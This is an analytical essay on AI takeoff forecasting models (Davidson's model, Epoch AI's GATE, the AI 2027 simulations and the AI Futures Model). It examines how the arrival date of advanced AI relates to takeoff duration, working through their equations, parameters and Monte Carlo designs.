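The model's published percentiles give some evidence about how takeoff's duration relates to its start date. Takeoff starts when AI can readily automate 20% of tasks, which happens by 2027.7 in a tenth of runs, by 2030.0 in a fifth and by 2038.3 in half. If duration were unrelated to start date, the percentiles for the two would imply that 6% or 7% of runs reach full automation by 2029.6. In the simulation 10% did, so runs that start early must tend to have shorter takeoffs than runs in general.

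This indirect calculation interpolates between a handful of percentiles, so it is a poor guide to the strength of the link, but the sign looks fairly secure for early takeoffs. Davidson's duration figures omit runs that don't finish by 2100. Including them would lengthen the typical takeoff and make the 10% even harder to explain by chance. Dating arrival at the end of takeoff can't explain the result either, because the calculation uses the start.

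### Why takeoff is faster if AGI is easier to build

Davidson gives two reasons for the strong relationship between difficulty and takeoff, the first being that the training requirement limits the gap. Using his median requirement of 10^36 FLOP and an existing training run of 3 × 10^24, he concludes that the gap must be under 7.5 OOMs, but those two numbers are about 11.5 OOMs apart. His figure may come from the spacing of the thresholds in the code, which gives a limit of about 7.7 OOMs.

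The limit matters a great deal when the requirement is low, because it forces the gap to be narrow. It matters little when the requirement is high, since few people expect a gap of 8 OOMs or more anyway. A high requirement therefore allows a wide gap but doesn't guarantee one.

His other reason is that companies can raise the share of the world's AI chips they use for a single training run only so far. Davidson estimated in 2023 that this share could still grow by 3 or 4 OOMs, but that by 2030 it would have only 1 or 2 OOMs left to grow. If AGI is easy to build, takeoff begins while the share can still grow a lot, but if it is difficult, companies will have used up most of that growth before takeoff begins and will have to cross the gap with slower kinds of progress.

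He gives two figures for the share's growth after wake-up, "~3X per year" and 72%. They don't match, because his growth rates are continuous, so 72% means the share roughly doubles every year. Doubling fits his total better, since it adds about 0.3 OOMs a year to the 0.4 from other sources, which gives the 0.7 OOMs a year he reports for the period when the share is still rising.

A narrow gap shortens takeoff more when the chip share can also rise. If companies can gain 1 OOM by raising the share and get no help from AI, Davidson estimates that a 4-OOM gap takes about 8 years to cross and a 2-OOM gap only two or three. Halving the gap cuts the time by more than half because the fast growth from raising the share covers half of the smaller gap but only a quarter of the larger one. Without any room to raise the share, the 2-OOM gap would take 5 years. Davidson attributes most takeoffs that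 last less than a year to this combination, along with the possibility that AI has already automated much of AI research by the time takeoff starts.

The same reasoning explains why very long takeoffs are rare in the model unless AGI is very hard to build. AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks could add around $10 trillion a year to the world economy. Davidson argues that investment would therefore rise sharply, AI would speed up its own development, and the largest training run would grow so fast that companies would reach AGI within about ten years. Takeoff could last decades only if AGI required an extremely large amount of effective compute. The argument depends on investors continuing to spend despite any disappointments, and the model has no mechanism for an AI slump. If investment collapsed during takeoff, takeoff could be long even if AGI needed only a modest amount of effective compute.

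### Why a wider gap brings AGI sooner

The gap works in the opposite direction, as the worked example showed. Davidson's full-length *Takeoff speeds report* attributes this to the earlier AI systems, which speed up AI development less if takeoff is fast.

In the table of thresholds, with a requirement of 10^36 FLOP and a gap of 4 OOMs, AI automates its first tasks at 10^30 FLOP. With a gap of 2 OOMs, it doesn't do so until 10^33, so people have to cover three more OOMs without help from AI. Wake-up also comes nearly 3 OOMs later, which delays the surge in investment. The takeoff is short, but it starts so late that AGI arrives later.

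This result confuses people, as the reviewer warned Davidson it would. He calls a narrow gap "aggressive" because it makes takeoff faster, but it also makes AGI arrive later. Setting every input to its aggressive value therefore doesn't produce the model's earliest arrival date. Davidson also thinks the world will probably avoid AGI until 2060 only if the requirement is high and the gap is narrow, because even with a high requirement, a wide gap would leave time for weaker AI to speed up the research.

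The trade-off also depends on everything else staying the same, which it may not. If the gap is wide because many tasks are hard to automate, parts of AI research could be harder to automate too, and early systems would then do less to bring AGI forward. The code instead makes easy tasks easier whenever the gap widens, which probably makes the trade-off look stronger than it is.

Across the whole simulation, the gap seldom changes while the requirement stays put, because the imposed correlation and the redrawing tie the two together. Three scenarios that Davidson compares with Cotra's forecasts suggest what happens when both change:

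| Training requirement | Effective FLOP gap | Year of full automation |
|---|---|---|
| about 10^33 FLOP | 3 OOMs | 2038 |
| about 10^36 FLOP | 4 OOMs | 2044 |
| about 10^39 FLOP | 6 OOMs | 2050 |

The wider gaps should bring arrival forward, but the higher requirements delay it by more. Wider gaps also take longer to cross, so late arrival goes with slow takeoff in this comparison. Davidson chose these pairs, so they illustrate his view of which combinations are plausible but aren't separate evidence for it.

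### Which inputs matter most

To find which inputs most affect takeoff speed, Davidson and Epoch AI moved each one from its conservative to its aggressive value while holding the others fixed. The table lists the seven Davidson considers most important, in order. He explains how the training requirement and the gap affect arrival. The entries for most other inputs are inferences from how the model works.

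| Rank | Input | Change that shortens takeoff | Effect of that change on full automation | Link between arrival and takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training requirement | Lower | Sooner | Positive |
| 2 | Effective FLOP gap | Narrower | Later | Negative |
| 3 | How much research speeds up when research effort doubles | More | Sooner | Positive |
| 4 | Returns to software research | Higher | Sooner | Positive |
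| 5 | How much easier AI research is to automate than the general economy | Much easier | Sooner | Positive |
| 6 | How much unautomated tasks hold back research | Less | Sooner | Positive |
| 7 | How far longer thinking can replace a larger training run | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The seventh input reflects that AI often performs better when it has more time to think. A company might match AGI with a smaller training run if it can afford to run the resulting AI for longer. Including this tradeoff brings AGI about five years closer in Davidson's best-guess scenario, but it could also bring the 20% milestone closer, so its effect on takeoff duration is hard to predict without running the model.

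Five of the other six inputs create a positive link, and only the gap clearly creates a negative one. The overall correlation is therefore likely to be positive, but one input can outweigh several others if the modeller is uncertain enough about it, as the worked example in the previous section showed. The gap ranks second, so its contribution may well be large.

Epoch AI calls the sensitivity analysis behind the ranking "superficial". The analysis measures each input's effect only with all the others at Davidson's best guess, and the reviewer pointed out that the effect could be quite different at other values. For example, extra room to raise the chip share can close most of a 1-OOM gap for a training run but makes much less difference to a 6-OOM gap. The reviewer suggested averaging each input's effect over many values of the others and testing inputs in pairs.

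Davidson also writes in a footnote that he has probably overestimated the correlations he built into the simulation, which makes extreme results too common. He adds that his sampling has the opposite effect, because it never draws an input from beyond its conservative or aggressive value. These two errors may partly cancel in the percentiles for takeoff. But the correlations favour runs in which everything goes quickly or everything goes slowly, so overestimating them probably makes arrival and takeoff look more closely linked on his chart than they should. The narrower input ranges don't reliably correct for this, because they limit the gap as well as the inputs that create a positive link.

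To check how much of the pattern comes from these choices, anyone who can run Epoch AI's code could set all the correlations to zero in the correlations tab of the model's input spreadsheet and compare the new chart with the old one. Some positive relationship between the requirement and the gap would remain, because the simulation would still redraw combinations that contradict what AI could do in 2023.

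Davidson's personal forecast for takeoff differs from the simulation's. He added about 10 percentage points to the probability of a takeoff shorter than a year, mainly because AI might improve in a sudden jump, and made takeoffs about 30% longer in general to allow for delays that the model ignores. His median stayed at 3 years, but his 10th percentile fell to 0.3 years and his 90th rose to 20. He adjusted the distribution of takeoff durations by eye, without assigning the new durations to particular runs, so they have no matching arrival dates and can't be plotted on the chart of takeoff against arrival.

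If companies are slow to put new AI to work in research, the delay he had in mind, the early systems contribute less, so AGI comes later and takeoff lasts longer. Uncertainty about such delays would therefore add to the positive correlation between arrival date and takeoff duration, but the simulation doesn't include it.

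## Epoch's GATE model: scenarios chosen by an optimising planner

Epoch AI has published only single trajectories from GATE, not a Monte Carlo simulation, so there is no joint distribution to compare with Davidson's. According to *GATE*, users of the model's website can change each input by hand or load a preset that sets the inputs to their 5th percentile, median or 95th percentile values. They can also save runs and compare them.

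Each of the three presets moves all the inputs together, which random draws would almost never do, so the presets don't amount to a small sample. For example, if four equally important inputs were independent and normally distributed, setting them all to their 95th percentiles would give a result beyond the 99.9th percentile.

Outsiders can't easily run the missing simulation. GATE has over forty parameters, and Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) notes that the code was still private or shared with only a handful of collaborators in February 2026. The article also reports an attempt to have the coding agent Claude Code rebuild GATE from the paper and the website. Many of the copy's predictions differed vastly from the original's, though more recent AI models may well do better. In GATE's documentation, Epoch AI says it plans to release an analysis of which parameters matter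 most.

Until then, readers can only infer how arrival and takeoff are related in GATE from its equations, its default values and a few published results. Arrival here means full automation, when AI can perform every economically useful task. Unlike Davidson's milestone, this includes physical work.

### What the planner decides

The planner tries to maximise the total value of consumption over time:

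total value = sum over all years t of e^(−(β − g)t) × (c^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η)

Here c is consumption per person, g is population growth and β is the rate at which the planner discounts the future, 5% a year by default. The parameter η, 1.45 by default, sets how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. Each year the planner divides world output among consumption, ordinary capital, AI chips, hardware research and software research. It also divides the world's effective compute between training AI and running it.

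By default the planner has perfect foresight. It knows that full automation is possible and how much effective compute it will take, so it can start paying for that compute decades in advance. To find the best plan, the software starts with a guess at 160 years of decisions (800 numbers) and repeatedly adjusts them to raise the total value. It shows users the first 80 years of the result.

Research has diminishing returns, and it also slows down as it nears a ceiling. GATE multiplies the growth rate of software introduced earlier, θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ, by

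(log S_max − log S) / (log S_max − log S_0)

where S_0 is software efficiency at the start of 2025 and S_max is the highest efficiency that algorithms can ever reach. This factor falls from 1 to 0 as software approaches that ceiling. By default the ceiling is 10,000 times the starting efficiency, so a hundredfold improvement cuts the growth rate in half even before the other terms have any effect. Hardware research follows the same equation with a higher ceiling. The default value of λ is 0.14 for both, which means that ten times as much research spending makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast.

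Chips respond more strongly to money, but the planner pays a steep premium for haste. If x is the number of chips the planner adds in a year, as a proportion of the existing stock, the default adjustment costs multiply the price of each chip by

((2x + 1)^4 − 1) / (8x)

Replacing the 30% of chips that wear out each year costs 2.3 times the basic price. Adding as many chips as already exist costs 10 times the basic price, and adding twice as many costs 39 times. Epoch AI chose a steep curve because chip production depends on a complicated supply chain, and a new factory typically takes around two years to build.

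In GATE, AI speeds up research only through the wider economy. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) points out that this rules out the usual picture of a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI improves its own software very quickly while the economy carries on much as before. Software efficiency could rise by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the economy grew by something like 1,000% a year. GATE therefore cannot produce the early, very short takeoffs that would follow from such an explosion, whatever inputs the user chooses.

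### From effective compute to automated tasks

GATE's mapping from effective compute to automation is similar to Davidson's. AI can perform 10% of tasks at the start. Once effective compute passes a lower threshold, the share rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute until it reaches 100%:

share of tasks = 10% + 90% × (log C − log threshold) / (log requirement − log threshold)

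By default, full automation requires 10^36.5 FLOP, which Epoch AI took from Cotra's report, with a range from 10^33 to 10^41. Extra thinking time can substitute for up to 2.5 orders of magnitude of training by default, so AI can perform every task once the largest training run reaches 10^34 FLOP. Running AI on the hardest tasks is still very expensive then, so the planner may not yet choose to do it.

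Users set the lower threshold indirectly, by entering the gap between it and the requirement as a fraction of the distance between the largest training run in early 2025 and the requirement. By default, that distance is 10.8 OOMs and the fraction is 0.55, so the gap is 5.9 OOMs. The paper's definition of the fraction puts the lower end of the gap at 20% of tasks, but in the equation the share starts rising from 10% and reaches 20% a ninth of the way across the gap.

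Because GATE sets the gap as a fraction, raising the requirement by 1 OOM without changing the fraction widens the gap by 0.55 OOMs. High requirements would therefore tend to go with wide gaps even if someone sampled the requirement and the fraction independently. Davidson had to specify a correlation to get this effect, and he redrew combinations that contradicted what AI could already do.

### Published dates and a rough reconstruction

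Few dated GATE results have been published. The AI Futures Project reports that with GATE's median parameters AGI arrives in 2034, but gives no date for the start of takeoff. Potlogea and Ho report that the economy grows by 23% in 2027 in the default run, and that growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks. If both sources used the same settings, these figures suggest that AI can do roughly 30% of tasks by 2027 and all of them about seven years later. According to the less specific March 2025 announcement of *GATE*, the economic gains arrive over roughly a decade, and even under conservative assumptions the world can build enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades.

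A rough year-by-year calculation with the default values gives similar dates. It assumes that spending on chips is $25 trillion in 2025 and grows by 20% a year, and that half of all effective compute goes to training. Hardware and software efficiency grow at their default starting rates, slowing as they approach their ceilings. The table changes one input at a time and uses the same spending in every row. GATE's planner would adjust its spending, so these results are illustrative, and the decimals are included only to show small differences.

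| Requirement for full automation | Gap as a fraction of the distance | Adjustment cost exponent | AI can do 20% of tasks | AI can do all tasks | Takeoff (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^36.5 | 0.55 | 4 | 2026.8 | 2035.1 | 8.3 |
| 10^33 | 0.55 | 4 | 2025.2 | 2028.8 | 3.6 |
| 10^41 | 0.55 | 4 | 2029.4 | 2050.6 | 21.2 |
| 10^36.5 | 0.4 | 4 | 2028.3 | 2035.1 | 6.8 |
| 10^36.5 | 0.8 | 4 | 2025.0 | 2035.1 | 10.1 |
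| 10^36.5 | 0.55 | 3 | 2026.4 | 2033.9 | 7.5 |
| 10^36.5 | 0.55 | 5 | 2027.0 | 2036.1 | 9.1 |

The training requirement has by far the largest effect. Raising it delays the start of takeoff and delays full automation by much more, which makes takeoff longer. This creates a positive correlation between arrival date and takeoff duration, however one dates arrival.

### Spending a fifth of world output at once

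The default planner immediately starts investing on a huge scale. The March announcement gave AI's share of world output as 20% from the first year, and Potlogea and Ho later put the best level of investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. That is about 125 times actual spending on AI computing, which Epoch AI estimates was about $200 billion a year. If spending doubled every three years, as Davidson assumed it would after wake-up, a 125-fold increase would take about 21 years.

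Because of the adjustment costs, 125 times the money buys only about four times as many chips in the first year, but that is enough to bring the start of takeoff very close to the start of the simulation. In the table, AI can do 20% of tasks by 2029 even with the highest requirement, whereas in half of Davidson's runs this happens after 2038. The date of full automation ranges from 2028 to 2050 over the same requirements. If takeoff nearly always starts within a few years of 2025, a late date for full automation is almost the same thing as a long takeoff, so a Monte Carlo version of GATE would probably show a very strong positive correlation between the two. Much of that correlation would come from dating arrival at the end of takeoff.

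In Davidson's model, investment surges only when AI can do about 6% of tasks, so a late takeoff still gets a surge. GATE's planner makes its big increase in 2025, however capable AI is. In the rough calculation, the largest training run grows by about 0.9 OOMs in 2027 but only 0.4 in 2035, because $25 trillion adds proportionally more to a small stock of chips than to a large one. AI therefore crosses the whole gap during the fast early years if the requirement is low, but crosses most of it later, at the slower pace, if the requirement is high. This should strengthen the positive link that comes from the requirement, although automation also makes the economy grow faster, which gives the planner more to invest later.

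Immediate investment should also weaken the negative link that comes from the gap. In Davidson's model, a wide gap brings AGI forward partly because weak AI systems appear early and attract investors. GATE's planner invests without waiting for those systems. A wide gap still raises output sooner, leaving more to spend on chips, but under the default adjustment costs, doubling the chip budget partway through takeoff buys only about a quarter more chips that year. Widening the gap would therefore start takeoff much earlier but bring full automation forward only slightly. The start date and the duration would still be clearly negatively correlated.

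How much the planner invests also depends on the requirement for full automation. If the requirement is low, the reward for early investment comes soon, so the planner has more reason to spend heavily, which speeds up progress both before and during takeoff. If it is very high, the planner discounts the distant reward. Davidson had to assume that investment tends to grow faster when the requirement is low, but in GATE this would probably follow from the planner's choices.

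Nothing like this surge took place in 2025. Potlogea and Ho discuss several possible reasons, including that AI companies capture only part of the benefit of their research and that investors fear future regulation, but they say they aren't sure why the model is so far from reality. Any correlation computed from the default settings would depend heavily on an investment boom that didn't happen.

### Research returns and adjustment costs

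Better research returns should bring full automation forward and shorten takeoff, since they speed up progress throughout. They have less effect on when takeoff starts, because software hasn't yet improved much by then and the S^(−φ) term has had little time to slow research. Variation in research returns should therefore make takeoff duration correlate positively with both the start and end dates of takeoff, and more strongly with the end date.

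How much progress slows as software improves depends on φ, for which Epoch AI gives two different default values. The paper sets φ at 0.32 for software. The documentation sets the ratio of λ to φ at 1.25, which makes φ about 0.11 when λ is 0.14. Once software is 100 times as efficient as in 2025, the documentation's value reduces the growth rate by about 40% and the paper's by 77%, ignoring the ceiling and any extra spending. Epoch AI seems to have calculated the paper's φ from a λ of 0.4 for researchers, then reduced λ to 0.14 to convert it from researchers to dollars without changing φ to match. If the website used the paper's values, research would slow down much more during takeoff, so takeoff would last longer and full automation would come later.

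Higher adjustment costs have a similar but smaller effect. Spending $25 trillion in the first year expands the stock of chips about twelvefold with an exponent of 3, sixfold with 4 and fourfold with 5. The difference shrinks later, when the planner expands the stock more slowly. In the table, raising the exponent from 3 to 5 delays full automation by about two years and lengthens takeoff by a year and a half. Later arrival therefore goes with a longer takeoff, but Epoch AI's range for the exponent is too narrow for this to matter much compared with the eight OOMs of uncertainty about the requirement.

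In the documentation, Epoch AI likewise lists the requirement, the gap fraction and the returns to hardware and software research as the parameters that matter most in its experience.

### Why the investor-uncertainty add-on is not a Monte Carlo

GATE has an add-on that makes the planner uncertain about how far automation can go. Even with the add-on, each run produces a single trajectory, so it doesn't simulate uncertainty about arrival.

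The user gives the planner a list of possible limits to automation and a probability for each. In the documentation's example, the planner starts with a 50% probability that AI can never automate more than half of all tasks, a 30% probability that the limit is 80%, and a 20% probability that there is no limit. The planner discards the first possibility when AI passes 50% of tasks, and the second when it passes 80%. In the documentation, the planner splits the first discarded probability equally between the two remaining possibilities, which gives 55% and 45%. The formula in the paper increases the remaining probabilities proportionally, which gives 60% and 40%.

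In either version, automation continues to the highest limit on the list, so AI always automates everything in this example. The probabilities change only how much the planner invests. A Monte Carlo simulation would instead draw the true limit at random for each run. The possibilities on the list also have the same lower threshold, and automation rises identically under each until it levels off, so the planner always knows how much compute full automation would take if it is possible.

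The add-on could still change the correlation between arrival date and takeoff duration. An unsure planner invests less at first and has reason to invest more each time AI passes a supposed limit. Investment then depends partly on what AI can already do, as in Davidson's model, so a late takeoff would trigger more of a surge in investment.

The size of this effect is unclear, because Potlogea and Ho's published results combine the add-on with others. One of these, the "R&D wedge", makes research look less rewarding to the planner, to reflect that companies don't capture all its benefits. On its own, it barely changes investment in 2025, but combined with investor uncertainty, it reduces investment from 24% of world output to around 15%. When they also prevented workers from moving to new tasks after automation, the economy grew by 12% a year at the point where AI had automated 40% of tasks.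 All three changes probably delay full automation and lengthen takeoff, but a comparison of two runs can't show how often late automation and long takeoff occur together.

### How far to trust individual runs

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the paper for Epoch AI, found the model's takeoff far too slow. He writes in Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan* that the results of the 95th-percentile preset were "much less aggressive than my median takeoff". That preset moves many inputs to extreme values at once, so his objection is mostly to the model's structure. He argues that its treatment of research and chip production in effect ignores superhuman AI, which could think much faster or better than people and might speed up chip factory construction. He spent about three hours on the review and skimmed some sections, but Potlogea and Ho also acknowledge that the model may be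 too conservative about AI research.

Epoch AI doesn't offer GATE's results as its own forecasts. It recommends the model for studying the general dynamics of automation and describes the numerical predictions as much less reliable. Potlogea and Ho call the 23% growth in 2027 far too aggressive to be plausible. The documentation also warns that GATE probably makes poor predictions close to full automation, the stage that determines both the arrival date and the end of takeoff.

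*GATE* does not model the difficulty of moving data between chips, a limitation that bears directly on late takeoffs. Research that the paper cites finds that this difficulty could severely limit training runs larger than about 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP. The default run needs 10^34 effective FLOP for full automation, which would be about 10^32 physical FLOP if software had become 100 times as efficient. The limit could therefore slow the last part of takeoff, especially when the requirement is high. Including it would probably strengthen the positive correlation.

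GATE also advances in one-year steps, so it can't distinguish a three-month takeoff from a nine-month one. About a tenth of the takeoffs in Davidson's main simulation last less than ten months.

The solver doesn't always find the best plan. Epoch AI warns that some combinations of inputs produce optimisation errors, and its earlier documentation suggests changing the inputs slightly to see whether a surprising result still holds. The website runs two automatic checks, one of which solves a simpler version of the planner's problem and flags a possible error if the simpler plan is better. The gap is one of three inputs for which the paper advises extra caution, because a very narrow gap makes automation jump suddenly. For extreme inputs the solver may find no answer, and one of the simulations Greenblatt started never finished.

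Anyone who ran GATE thousands of times would have to decide what to do with the runs that failed. Dropping them would mainly remove runs with extreme inputs, including the narrow gaps that produce the shortest takeoffs. The correlation among the remaining runs could then differ from the one the equations imply.

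## The AI 2027 forecasts: one simulation for arrival, another for takeoff

The two forecasts behind AI 2027 come from separate Monte Carlo simulations, whereas GATE produces single trajectories. One simulation draws the date the superhuman coder arrives. The other starts every run in March 2027 and draws the time from then to superintelligence. No run in either simulation draws both an arrival date and a takeoff duration.

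### Dating the superhuman coder

Lifland and Jurkovic estimated the date in two ways. The simpler method extends a trend in AI's *time horizon*, as measured by METR, a research group that tests AI systems. An 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, the starting value for March 2025, means that AI succeeds at 80% of the tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes. Each run draws how quickly the horizon doubles and how long it must be for AI to count as a superhuman coder. Lifland's median for the required length is 10 years of work, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years.

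In 45% of the runs with Lifland's original settings, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, then all the doublings together, however many there are, take at most

4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

so the horizon passes any requirement by December 2028, even without AI speeding up research. Raising the requirement from one month to 1,200 years delays such a run by only about 13 months, compared with more than five years if the doubling time stayed constant. In Davidson's model, a demanding target is a major cause of late arrival and long takeoff. In nearly half of these runs, how demanding the target is makes little difference even to arrival.

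Lifland gives more weight to the second method. It starts from the date when AI reaches a top human score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, and adds the time to close the remaining gaps, such as handling large codebases and working without feedback. The simulation measures each gap in months of progress at the 2024 rate. It draws the gap sizes with a positive correlation, because if one skill is hard to automate, the others probably are too. It then shortens the total to account for AI's help, using a progress multiplier that rises towards a value drawn for the superhuman coder. Lifland's median for that value is 8.5 and Jurkovic's is 5.5.

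In May 2025 Lifland revised both methods, with these results for his own settings:

| Method | Superhuman coder, April version (median and 80% range) | Superhuman coder, May version (median and 80% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | August 2027 (October 2025 to 2039) | February 2029 (April 2026 to 2052) |
| RE-Bench and gaps | December 2028 (December 2025 to after 2050) | March 2030 (February 2026 to 2095) |

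Most of the delay came from a better treatment of diminishing returns to software research, which moved the two medians by 13 and 8 months. Lifland also treated the rate at which doublings shorten as uncertain, and made the shortening more likely to start as the time horizon grows. Lifland and Jurkovic later reported a bug that had made the progress multiplier rise too quickly on the way to the superhuman coder. The bug affected the median arrival date by about nine months. The May revision covered only the arrival simulation.

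### From the superhuman coder to superintelligence

Kokotajlo and Lifland place two milestones between the superhuman coder and superintelligence. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, which can do the whole job of the best human AI researcher, including choosing experiments, but faster and in many copies. The second is a superintelligent AI researcher, which is twice as far above the company's best human researcher as that person is above the median one.

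For each step, every run draws a human-only time, which is how long the company's researchers would need without AI help, extra computing power or new colleagues. The progress multiplier has a fixed value at each milestone and rises exponentially in between.

| Step | Human-only years (median and 80% range) | Progress multiplier | Median calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 15% chance of 0, otherwise 4 (1.5 to 10) | 5 to 25 | 0.3 |
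| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | 0.3 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 |

If a step needs H human-only years and the multiplier rises from m₁ to m₂ along the way, the step takes

H × (1/m₁ − 1/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁)

calendar years. For the median human-only times, this gives 0.4, 0.3 and 0.16 years. The first figure drops to 0.3 after allowing for the 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher.

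The last two human-only times depend heavily on a single draw. Call it y, the years people would need to get from AI that matches the company's median researcher to a superhuman AI researcher. Its median is 5 years, with an 80% range from 1 to 25. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that 10 years' worth of research, at the 2025 pace, came before that stretch. They also assume that the next step needs twice as many doublings of total research, so its human-only time is

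(10 + y) × ((10 + y) / 10)² − (10 + y)

which is 19 years if y is 5. The last step uses a similar formula, with a second random draw for how large a jump superintelligence requires. The simulation also gives y a correlation of 0.8 with the human-only time for the first step, so a run that is slow at one stage tends to be slow at all of them.

The next table follows four values of y through the last two steps, with the size of the final jump at its median.

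| y (years) | Human-only years, second step | Human-only years, last step | Calendar time for both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 16 days |
| 5 | 19 | 80 | 5 months |
| 10 | 60 | 560 | 1.9 years |
| 25 | 394 | 18,000 | 36 years |

A 25-fold range in one input becomes a range of more than 800-fold in the duration.

### Why takeoffs were either very fast or very slow

The spread is so wide because research speeds itself up in some runs and stalls in others. The outcome depends on r, the number of times AI's research ability doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If y is 5, total research grows from 10 years' worth to 15, which is about 0.6 doublings. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that this growth multiplies research speed by about 5, or 2.3 doublings, so r is about 4. Davidson's best guess in 2022 was 2, and he later lowered it to 1.2.

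To double the progress multiplier, total research must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the previous one, but AI now does research twice as fast. The ratio of one doubling time to the one before it, called b, is

b = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is above 1, b is below 1 and the doublings get shorter and shorter. If r is below 1, they get longer.

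The value of r falls during takeoff. In the second step of a median run, the multiplier rises tenfold while total research grows from about 15 years' worth to 34, so r is about 2.77, which gives a b of 0.64. In the last step, the multiplier rises eightfold while total research grows to about 129 years' worth, so r is about 1.56, which gives a b of 0.78.

If the first doubling takes a month and b stays at 0.78, the later doublings together take less than another four months. If b is 1.2 instead, roughly the median in the later AI Futures Model, the tenth doubling alone takes five months. Because the multipliers are fixed, a run with a long human-only time has a low r. In the second step, r falls below 1 when y exceeds about 22 years, which happens in roughly an eighth of runs.

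The simulation leaves out compute growth because Kokotajlo and Lifland didn't have time to add it. A real company whose software research stalled could still buy more chips, train larger models and run more experiments. The omission mostly lengthens slow takeoffs, because new chips would make little difference to a takeoff that lasts a few months but could take decades off one that would otherwise last 36 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland also thought the million-year figure for the last step was probably too high.

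### Separate draws and a fixed starting date

The two simulations share no random draws. The code instructions in Jurkovic and Lifland's *AI 2027 Timelines and Takeoff Simulations* direct users to a separate folder for each simulation, with its own parameter file and scripts. No step passes a date from the arrival simulation to the takeoff simulation. Each takeoff run adds its duration to March 2027, so the median date for superintelligence is April 2028, with an 80% range from June 2027 to after 2100.

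The date of the superhuman coder is the same in every published takeoff run. The correlation between takeoff duration and the date of superintelligence is therefore exactly 1, and the correlation between duration and the date of the superhuman coder is undefined.

The takeoff simulation assumes that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, so its median date for superintelligence can be earlier than the arrival forecast's median for the superhuman coder without contradicting it. After the May revision, Lifland's preferred method had a median of March 2030 for the superhuman coder, almost two years after the takeoff simulation's median for superintelligence.

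One could make an overall forecast by adding a date drawn from the first simulation to a duration drawn from the second. Start date and duration would then be uncorrelated by construction. The median takeoff would last about 13 months whether the superhuman coder arrived in 2027 or 2045. Duration would still correlate positively with the date of superintelligence, because a longer takeoff ends later.

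Adding the two medians isn't reliable either. Lifland gives an example from his newer forecasts in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an August 2026 interview on the AXRP podcast. His median dates for the automated coder and for AI that matches top experts at nearly every cognitive task are three years apart, but his median for the time between them is about 1.25 years. Both distributions have long tails of late dates, which push the median of the sum beyond the sum of the medians.

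### What the forecasters believed about the link

Drawing the two independently would also misrepresent what the forecasters thought. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the human-only times for a world in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. They argue that most obstacles that could prevent a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would also prevent a superhuman coder, so the coder's arrival would be evidence that those obstacles don't exist. The argument doesn't establish how takeoff would go if the coder arrived in 2040. Whatever had delayed the coder might have been solved by then, or it might be a sign of further obstacles.

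Lifland is more explicit in the AXRP interview, where he calls takeoff speed and the time until full coding automation "quite correlated in our view". Both are uncertain in large part because it is unclear how much computing power and algorithmic progress a given capability requires. If companies automate coding within a year, they evidently needed less of these inputs than many people expected, and they will probably need less for the remaining milestones too. This is a reason to expect a positive correlation between arrival date and takeoff duration even when arrival is dated at the start of takeoff, but neither AI 2027 simulation includes it.

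The easiest way to link arrival date and takeoff duration would have been through the progress multiplier. The arrival simulation draws the superhuman coder's multiplier from a wide range, 2.5 to 40 in Lifland's case, while the takeoff simulation always uses 5. Suppose 40 months of progress at the 2024 rate remain, algorithms account for half of that progress, and the multiplier starts at 1.1. With the corrected code, closing the gap takes about 32 months if the superhuman coder's multiplier is 2.5 and about 20 months if it is 40. In the takeoff simulation, doubling all the multipliers would halve the duration. Using the same draw in both simulations would therefore make early arrival go with fast takeoff.

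Compute growth could have created a second link between arrival date and takeoff duration. The original arrival simulation halves the rate of compute scaling from 2029. If the takeoff simulation had included compute growth on the same schedule, compute would have grown more slowly after a superhuman coder arrived in 2035 than after one arrived in 2027. Takeoff would then tend to last longer after a late arrival, especially in runs where software research stalls.

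Lifland and Jurkovic also asked professional forecasters at FutureSearch, a forecasting company, when the superhuman coder would arrive. Their combined median was 2032, compared with Lifland's 2028 using the same method. The FutureSearch forecasters also expected a slower takeoff, with medians of 0.55 years for the first step and 1 year for the second, compared with 0.3 years for each in the simulation. Only three or four people answered each question, and they estimated takeoff on the assumption that the relevant milestone would arrive in 2027. Their answers show that people who expect late arrival may also expect slow takeoff, but not how any of them thought takeoff would change with the arrival date.

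The AI 2027 story combines an early superhuman coder, in March 2027, with a fast takeoff that reaches superintelligence that December, a combination chosen by hand. Lifland says in the interview that changing the story's dates would have taken a lot of work, so the takeoff forecast influenced the spacing of the milestones but otherwise mainly explained the reasoning behind the story.

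## The AI Futures Model: arrival and takeoff in one simulation

Unlike the AI 2027 simulations, the AI Futures Model uses one set of draws for both arrival and takeoff. With Lifland's inputs from December 2025, the automated coder's median arrival date was late 2030, and the median takeoff from that point to superintelligence lasted about five years. Takeoff lasted less than one year in 26% of runs and less than three years in 43%.

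When the model came out, Kokotajlo wrote that simulations with early arrival dates tend to have fast takeoffs, and the AI Futures Project published one figure that shows this. Most of the reasons for the link can be seen in the model's equations.

### From automated coding to better software

The model first restates METR's time-horizon trend in terms of effective compute instead of calendar time. To do this, it calculates how fast effective compute would have grown with human researchers alone. It then extends the trend until the time horizon reaches the length sampled for the automated coder in that simulation. The effective compute at that point is the amount the automated coder requires, and the model uses the time horizon only to find this amount.

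As effective compute approaches that requirement, the share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve. Total coding labour, L, is

L = (average of G^(−2) over all coding tasks)^(−1/2)

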